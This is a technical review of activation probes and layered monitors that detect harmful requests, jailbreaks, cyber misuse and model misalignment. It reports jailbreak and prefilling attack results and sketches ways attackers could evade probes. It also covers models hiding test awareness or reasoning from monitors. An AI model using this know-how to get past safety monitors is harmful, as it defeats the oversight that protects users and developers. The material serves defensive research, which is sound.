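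Inserted text can help even when it isn't a header. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and fitted a probe at the end of the question. They used a version of GPT-4o and passages labelled by experts. The probe was more accurate than one at the end of the bare passage, especially when there were few training examples. The question also helped, or at least did no harm, when the test passages were in a different language or format from the training passages. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, which could also explain part of the header's advantage.

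The written tokens still carry a usable safety signal, though it is weaker than what a guard can extract from the text. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, 2026) describes a probe that reads every written token without inserting any. It combines hidden states from several layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' probes read one layer at a time. When Zibakhsh and colleagues set SingProbe's threshold to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 71.8% of unsafe answers, compared with 84.7% for a dedicated guard.

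### Do harmful and harmless prompts overlap inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues report that hidden states taken right after the prompt are "entangled", meaning harmful and harmless cases overlap. They say this is one reason jailbreaks succeed and probes on the prompt can fail. Yet Kwon's probe, applied at the same position, perfectly separated harmful and harmless cases on one model.

The prompts probably explain most of the disagreement. Kwon used openly harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Zhang and colleagues used WildChat, a set of real conversations, and WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Doda found both results with a single probe, which caught nearly all plain harmful requests but missed many of the same requests when they were placed inside jailbreak templates.

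Zhang and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the overlap as well. Their labels describe the answers, and at the end of the prompt there is no answer yet. Their evidence is also a t-SNE plot, which reduces 4,096 dimensions to two, and the accuracy figures printed on it come from classifiers given only those two coordinates. Groups that overlap in the plot can still be separable for a probe that uses all the dimensions. The plot also shows the written tokens becoming more entangled as the answer grows, but the reduction to two dimensions may exaggerate that too. The probes on full hidden states are better evidence for the header's advantage.

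### Prefilled answers of up to 2,500 tokens

The prefilling tests required long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it complied with every request in four test sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then prefilled other models with the beginnings of these answers.

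The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens prefilled. The middle column gives the lowest and highest rates across the four sets. A model without an added check counted as refusing if a stock refusal phrase appeared in its next 50 tokens.

| Defence | Harmful answers refused or flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse in mid-answer | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
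| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate guard | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Inserted header, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The second row shows Qi and colleagues' method, which became less effective as the prefilled text grew longer. The header probe stayed near 100% at every length up to 2,500 tokens on all nine open-weight models.

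The 0.4% in the last column includes only the probe's false alarms. Gemma itself refused 14.0% of these harmless prompts, and adding a probe doesn't remove those refusals.

The requests in all four sets are openly harmful, and the inserted header can attend to the request as well as the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt would probably detect most of these requests too, as one did in Kwon's tests. The results show that the header's signal is still detectable after thousands of tokens of harmful text, but they don't show that detection required the answer. Prefilling a harmful opening after a harmless request would test that, but the study doesn't include such a case.

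Zhang and colleagues could test only the rethinking variant on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, because outsiders can't access its hidden states. Users can't insert the header either, so they added a second assistant message after the prefilled one. It contained just the word "assistant", since Anthropic's interface rejects empty messages. On AdvBench, Claude refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token opening. With the extra message, it refused over 95% even after 500 tokens. Across all four sets, the refusal rate without the extra message fell to between 0% and 15% as the openings grew longer, while the extra message kept it at 90% or above.

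Rethinking works only as well as the model's own refusals. It did poorly on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while a probe on the same inserted header stayed near 100%. This fits the evidence that models compute harmfulness and refusal separately. Rethinking tests whether the model refuses, while the probe, trained on labels for harmful text, detects harmfulness in the conversation so far.

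### Jailbreaks, where the model writes the harmful text itself

Jailbreaks are a harder test because the disguise can hide the harm when the reading is taken on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used four attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites of a request at once and drops the weak ones. The software checked the answers every 25 tokens. The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

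| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Header probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

These results are stronger evidence for reading in mid-answer than the prefilling results, because these prompts had already got past the models' own refusals. The probe brought every average attack success rate on AdvBench down to 5% or less. It did slightly worse on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, with averages of 3.5% to 8.0%. It did worst against GCG attacks on Qwen, which still succeeded 16% of the time on AdvBench and 18% on JailbreakBench.

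Granite Guardian beat the probe on four of the five models, so the probe's main advantages are that it needs less compute and raises fewer false alarms on XSTest.

None of the four attacks tried to evade the probe, so the near-perfect figures are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who did. An attacker with the weights could extend GCG's search to strings that also keep the probe's score low at every check. An attacker without the weights could note which answers the service cuts off and reword the request until an answer runs to the end.

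### Could the probe be recognising a style?

A deliberately misaligned GPT model wrote both the harmful answers used to fit the probe and the prefilled text used in the tests, while the harmless training examples came from WildChat and WildJailbreak. The printed samples of harmful text share a recognisable style, opening with "Absolutely, here is" and promising exhaustive, highly detailed instructions. A probe could score very well on such data by recognising that style, much as Safe Transformer's encoder seems to have learned which dataset a prompt resembled. This may explain some of the 99.5% accuracy and some of the success against prefilling.

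That can't be the whole explanation, because in the jailbreak tests the attacked models wrote the harmful answers themselves and the probe still caught nearly all of them. The probe also doesn't flag every long, detailed answer. On Gemma, it flagged between 0% and 1.8% of answers on seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But even the 0.3% rate on general-knowledge questions would mean 3,000 false alarms per million answers.

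A more direct test would compare safe and unsafe answers to the same request. *SafeRI* (2026) did this for a different detector, which monitors the answers of models that accept both images and text. For each XSTest prompt, the test used one answer opening that refuses or redirects and one that shows willingness to comply. The detector caught 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Since there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe openings, it flagged about 12% of the safe ones. The header probe might do better or worse, but this rate gives an idea of how much harder it is to judge such pairs than to recognize ordinary conversations as harmless. The *SingProbe Technical Report* addresses the same problem in training by pairing each unsafe request in its synthetic data with both harmful and safe answers, so that the request alone doesn't reveal the label.

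### After fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the signal survives fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama 2 7B with LoRA, either on Alpaca's harmless instructions or on harmful answers, and repeated the attacks at several points during training.

The probe held up well against prefilling. After 1,000 steps of harmless training, it still flagged more than 99% of answers on Gemma with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. By comparison, the refusal rate of a model trained with Qi and colleagues' method fell from 90% to 10% within 50 steps. After harmful training, the probe still flagged about 90% of the prefilled answers on Gemma and nearly all of them on Llama.

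The results for jailbreaks are much less reassuring. On the original Gemma, AutoDAN succeeded against the probe 2% of the time. It succeeded 34% of the time after 100 steps of harmless training and 50% after 500 steps. TAP's success rate rose to 26%. Harmful training did less damage, with AutoDAN succeeding at most 20% of the time. On Llama, AutoDAN's success rate never passed 4% after harmless training, but GCG's rose to 18%.

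Oddly, harmless training did more damage, which may be partly due to the scoring. An attack counted as successful whenever no check flagged the answer, whether or not the answer was harmful. If the retrained Gemma responded to AutoDAN's long prompts with confused or innocuous text, the probe would have been correct not to flag it. Fine-tuning may instead have moved the hidden states away from those the probe was fitted on. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to judge whether the answers were harmful.

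The researchers also switched off the LoRA weights during the header check, so that the original model processed the header while attending to the retrained model's cache. After 500 steps of harmless training, this lowered AutoDAN's success on Gemma from 50% to 38% but raised GCG's from 18% to 36%. It made almost no difference for prefilling.

### Training a token for the purpose

The header was not designed for monitoring, and Zhang and colleagues suggest training a dedicated token that might carry a stronger signal. The software would insert this token and a probe would read its hidden state, whereas monitoring with the red flag token relies on the probability the model assigns to it. Nobody seems to have published such a token for safety, but two systems come close.

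*Glance* (2026) uses trained probe tokens for a different task, sorting documents by relevance to a search. It appends the tokens to the text and switches on a LoRA adapter only while the model processes them. The model runs on its original weights everywhere else, so its ordinary chat output doesn't change. Restricting the adapter this way reduced accuracy very little. On one test, the ranking score was 0.740, compared with 0.744 when the adapter was active on every token. Training took 17 minutes on one GPU.

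The other system, ToRA, is built for safety but inserts no token. Zibakhsh and colleagues run a second computation alongside the model as it generates text. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the two computations share the lower half of the 28 layers. In the upper half, the second uses LoRA weights trained to detect harm, while the model's own computation continues normally and produces the next word. Both read the same cache, and the second computation doesn't change the text. For training, a guard model located where each unsafe answer turned unsafe, so that the text before that point could be labelled safe.

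| Checker | Unsafe answers caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe, on written tokens | 71.8% | 48.5% | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard | 84.7% | 61.0% | 85.9% |

Training the reader for its job thus closed nearly all of the gap between a low-compute probe and a full guard. The table also gives reason for caution about the header probe's near-perfect scores. On these 813 answers, even the separate guard missed 39% at a false alarm rate of 1%, and nobody has reported the header probe's results on them.

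Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitoring prompt could act as a trigger for a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour, since the prompt reveals that a check is under way. A dedicated token that appears only during checks would be an especially clear trigger. The assistant header doesn't have this drawback because it begins every ordinary answer.

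## Probes in deployed AI systems

A monitor on a live service has to process every conversation, and nearly all of them are harmless, so it must use little compute and raise very few false alarms. Probes easily meet the compute requirement, but keeping false alarms rare is harder. Developers mostly handle this by using a probe to flag suspicious conversations, which a larger, slower monitor then evaluates.

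### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this arrangement on conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. A high-stakes conversation can be innocent, as it usually is when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the training examples. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, which a probe could have learned instead of the stakes. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded ambiguous examples and any that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "trivial". The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. The test data came from six other collections, including medical and mental-health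 texts.

A linear probe can score every token, but the service needs one score for the whole conversation. Suppose four tokens score −1, −1, 5 and −1. The last token's score is −1, the mean is 0.5, and the maximum is 5. The highest average of any two neighbouring tokens is 2. The researchers tried all these methods and two kinds of weighted average. One gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the other, called an attention probe, learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

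Weighted averages and the plain mean worked best, while using only the last token did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Doda also found, with jailbreak templates, that the last token can lose information from earlier in a prompt.

The attention probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, the probes were about as good as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the compute. They had a higher AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B when it was prompted to classify the text, but a lower one than a fine-tuned version of the same model. The larger prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, also did better than the probes.

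At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be the sole basis for acting on users' conversations, but that a probe could be a good first filter. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For a given computing budget, the combination did better than either monitor alone. Combining them helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, presumably because they made different mistakes.

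The median is a good place to look for doubtful cases in this test because half the examples were high-stakes. In a service where only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the median request is plainly harmless, so a deployed system needs another rule for choosing what to send on. It may also need labelled examples from its own setting, since adding just 32 of them improved the probe's accuracy.

### Scoring every token as the model writes

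Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. It increased computation by 23%, and attackers could get past it by having the model write in code words defined only in the prompt.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the pair. A probe on the guarded model gets the same context with almost no extra compute, because the model's hidden states at the answer's tokens already reflect the prompt.

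Their probe joins the hidden states from all *L* layers into one long list and computes a score, or logit, for each token:

z_t = w·[h_t^1; …; h_t^L] + b

The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one and harmless in the other, pushing its score towards 0.5. The researchers made two changes to deal with this problem and with stray high scores.

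The first is smoothing. The software averages the logits of the last *M* tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Anthropic set M = 16, but a four-token example shows the effect of smoothing. Logits of −4, −4, 6 and −4 average −1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.18. Without smoothing, the third token would have given 0.998 and raised an alarm. Logits of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92, so moderate scores that persist produce a higher probability than a single spike.

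The second change weights the loss towards the tokens with the highest smoothed scores. The weight of each token is

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j/τ)

With τ = 1, the value Anthropic used, three positions with smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 2 get weights of about 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.20, compared with 1.50 for a plain average, because the low scores at the harmless opening hardly count. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.03 instead of 0.83, because nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken high score. This larger penalty suits a live monitor, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer. Each of the two changes lowered attack success, and using both lowered it most.

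Running the probe takes about 2 × layers × width operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, this is about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and it missed more when it used fewer layers. It did better than a small separate classifier and nearly as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. An attack counted as blocked even if the probe flagged it only late in the answer, so the true attack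 success rate may be higher.

### A probe first, then a classifier

Averaging the probe's logits with those of the Haiku classifier worked much better than either alone. The two disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe picks up something the classifiers miss. The production system therefore uses both. The probe reads every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is

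z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4 (invented numbers), the final logit is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33. The probe alone flagged the exchange as suspicious, but the combined score rates it as probably harmless. The false alarm therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the average cost of such a system as

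cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second stage. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the guarded model, and the classifier 25%. Sending on 5.5% of traffic gives a total of about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. The weakness is that an attack the probe scores as safe never reaches the classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that attackers might find the weaker first stage easier to fool, and they hadn't tested their system against people trying to do so.

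The 2026 study did include such tests. Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
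|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no strategy got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

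The saving in computation is very large, but the evidence of greater robustness rests on small counts. 198,000 attempts would have found three or four vulnerabilities at the old pair's rate of discovery. They found only one, which is encouraging but could be luck. Bounty programmes can also miss what more skilled attackers find. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

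Refusals fell less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. In the introduction, the researchers compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version. But when the new study measured the old pair of classifiers on live traffic, they refused only 0.073%, and two of the systems without a probe refused less than the one with it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. That rate still means 500 refusals per million requests, most of which would be mistakes if real attacks are rare enough.

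### Prompts of up to a million tokens

Google DeepMind's researchers had to handle much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests can closely resemble ordinary security work, and they can appear before, after or between whole code repositories pasted into the prompt.

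Probes trained on short prompts often miss harmful requests in long prompts because the surrounding text dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 6 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 40-token prompt, the mean score is 2.5 and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is about −1, so the probe misses it. Attention probes have a similar problem. Their weights add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so many irrelevant tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh the few that matter.

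Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer, which is also true of the red flag token. One probe that took the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues chose lies between these extremes. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and uses the highest result:

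score = max_t [Σ_j α_j·v_j / Σ_j α_j], with *j* running over the ten tokens up to *t*

Here v_j is a token's score and α_j its learned weight. A short request can fill a ten-token window, and using ten tokens makes a single odd one less likely to decide the result. The full probe does this calculation with ten separate sets of weights. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, search for probe designs automatically. It found one that performed about as well.

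| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless short prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
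| Sliding-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy customers. False alarms on harmless security questions get the least weight. Training on long prompts also works well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The probe's design mattered far more than the random starting point of its training. The researchers trained each design 100 times, but keeping the best version usually helped only a little.

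These probes still miss many disguised attacks. The sliding-window probe missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories and 26.3% of attacks that built up over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% and 13.5%, respectively. But the probe wrongly flagged only 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

Combining the probe with Flash again worked best. The probe classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty is large enough that the ranking could change. Even at a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, the combination had a lower error than Flash.

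Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed Google's later deployment of probes against cyber-misuse in public versions of Gemini. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on LessWrong, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run systems in which a probe makes the first check.

Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Attackers who can optimise against a model's internals have defeated probes in research settings.

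### Finding the harmful step in an agent's work

An AI agent that works on a computer for hours may take hundreds of harmless steps and a few harmful ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the company Reflection AI describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which is meant to find the harmful steps as they happen. The probe scores every token of the user's requests and of the model's reasoning, replies and commands.

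The probe reads one layer of Beam, Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model. It compresses each hidden state from 5,120 numbers to 64 and passes the result to a small recurrent network, which updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. The score can therefore depend on information from earlier in the session that the current hidden state doesn't contain. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

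Anthropic and Google trained their probes on one label per exchange or prompt. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and label each chunk by answering a series of questions about policy. A chunk stayed unlabelled if the answers left its status unclear. The training data contained over a million labelled chunks from about 52,000 conversations. Some came from real use and outside vendors, and the rest from an automated attacker the researchers built.

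A probe trained on chunk labels was much better at finding harmful requests than one trained on a single label per session, scoring 0.900 compared with 0.641 on a form of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947 on the same measure.

The main comparison was with Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model that read the text and rated each chunk. The researchers set thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then kept the thresholds fixed.

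| Test | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is clearly better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, but the two are almost equal at detecting whether a session contains any. The comparison also gives the probe some advantage, because the probe was trained on the same kind of labels that the test uses, whereas Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model following written instructions. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

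The validation sessions were unusually difficult, and the probe flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At the same setting, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. The language models flagged 0.09% or less, though they judged each session as a whole instead of token by token. A service with a million harmless coding sessions a day would still get about 5,600 false alarms a day from the probe, which is a strong reason to use a second stage.

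The probe also has to raise its alarm early enough for someone to act. The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful test sessions, and before it in 279. In 795 sessions it came later, perhaps after the damage was done, and in the remaining 168 the probe raised no alarm.

To test the probe against jailbreaks, the researchers replayed attacks that had already worked on Beam. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's turn. By this measure, the probe reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and the number of harmful behaviours with at least one successful attack fell from 77 to 16, out of 88 tested. The automated attacker that produced these attacks had never received feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe resists someone trying to evade it.

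Many of the training sessions took place in simulated environments, where a language model generates the output of each command without running it. Training on these sessions largely carried over to sessions in which the commands ran, at least within the researchers' own test programme. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the synthetic programme but only 72.7% of those from deployment. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the probe would transfer to other deployed systems.

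The probe works for only one model and one fixed policy on cyber misuse, and extending it to biological weapons would need new data and tests. Its labels come from a language model, and the evaluation leaves out chunks that the labeling model couldn't clearly classify. Nobody has tested whether the probe would catch a model that tries to evade monitoring.

Running the probe adds a small overhead. On a server with four GPUs and 64 simultaneous users, sharing a GPU with the probe reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%. A count of arithmetic operations alone would have left out most of this overhead, because the server holds back each token until its score arrives.

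### Watching the model itself

Developers also use activations to look for model misbehaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation, and finally human responders. The system works on the same principle as those for catching harmful users but has more stages.

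Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to catch misbehaviour, but it may be getting less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations.

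A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so they probably have no probe for a kind of misbehaviour they didn't foresee. Anthropic's researchers have therefore built tools that turn activations into text. The best documented is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

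While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. They had to confirm these findings with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a description with false details could still help the second copy rebuild the hidden state. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* notes that invented details are a known problem and that the descriptions take a lot of computation to produce.

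By December 2026, some of Anthropic's production monitors were based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey cautions that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

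## Whether probes detect harm or only topic and wording

Safe Transformer's encoder seems to have learned which dataset a prompt resembled rather than whether it was harmful. Probes can fail in the same way, because researchers often train them on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another.

### How a probe learns the source

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers. The first is 3 if a prompt is worded like a certain benchmark of harmful requests, which all begin "Write a tutorial on how to", and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise. A probe is trained on harmful prompts from the benchmark, with hidden states of (3, 1), and harmless everyday questions, with hidden states of (0, 0). Fitting normally favours small weights, so the probe relies most on the number that differs most between the two groups, which is the one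 for wording. Its weights might be w = (1.2, 0.4), with a bias of b = −2. The harmful prompts then score 0.88 and the harmless ones 0.12, so the probe classifies every training prompt correctly.

A request for a bread-baking tutorial, written in the benchmark's wording, has the hidden state (3, 0) and scores 0.83, so the probe flags it. A harmful question in everyday wording has the hidden state (0, 1) and scores 0.17, so the probe misses it. The training data could not correct these errors because wording and harm always occurred together in it and wording was the stronger signal.

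In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier identified the source dataset of real prompts with 96.6% accuracy. The study also tested probes on datasets left out of training, one at a time. Their AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower than in ordinary cross-validation, where the test prompts are new but come from the same datasets as the training prompts. The drop doesn't prove that the probes relied on the source. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, note that the dataset-specific features identified in that study did not turn out to cause the gap.

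### From 98% to almost nothing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families in *False Sense of Security*. They trained a standard classifier on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifier was over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

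The researchers describe the drop in accuracy on new data as 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on new harmless instructions and 56 to 99 points on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%, far worse than guessing, because it classified nearly every harmful request in AdvBench as harmless. A plausible reason is that the probe had learned to tell questions from instructions. Its harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions.

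Each of these test sets contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. The figures don't show whether harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. If they did, a different threshold would have helped.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. The test on familiar data is therefore easy to pass using wording alone, but the probes may not rely on the same words.

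In the next, more informative experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing.

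Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words such as "kill". The words that most strongly triggered the harm probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) include "say", "top" and "stopped", which aren't alarming.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests and nearly all the harmless ones. The models can therefore tell harmful plain prompts from harmless ones, even where the probes failed to find the distinction. The comparison doesn't include the prompts with harmless replacements, so it doesn't show whether asking the models would also work on those.

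### Evidence that some probes read more than words

XSTest can also provide evidence for probes, because its harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes to part of XSTest on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test used a type of harmless prompt left out of training, together with the harmful prompts with the same kind of alarming wording, so the probe could not succeed by memorising which words were dangerous.

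The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a classifier's given only the text, so the probes must have used something in the hidden states beyond the word and character patterns available to that classifier. The advantage was less consistent on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

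Another way to improve a probe is to prompt the model to classify the input before reading its activations. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to do this and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, much as Tillman and Mossing had done with questions about a passage. In tests of three models on datasets left out of training, the instruction raised average AUROC by up to about 0.04. The gain was smallest for the model whose probe already scored near the maximum.

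An instruction to sort the input into unexplained classes "A" and "B" helped the probe about as much as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign". The real names added a benefit mainly at very low false positive rates. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the probe detects harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does.

### A probe that separates two harmless collections

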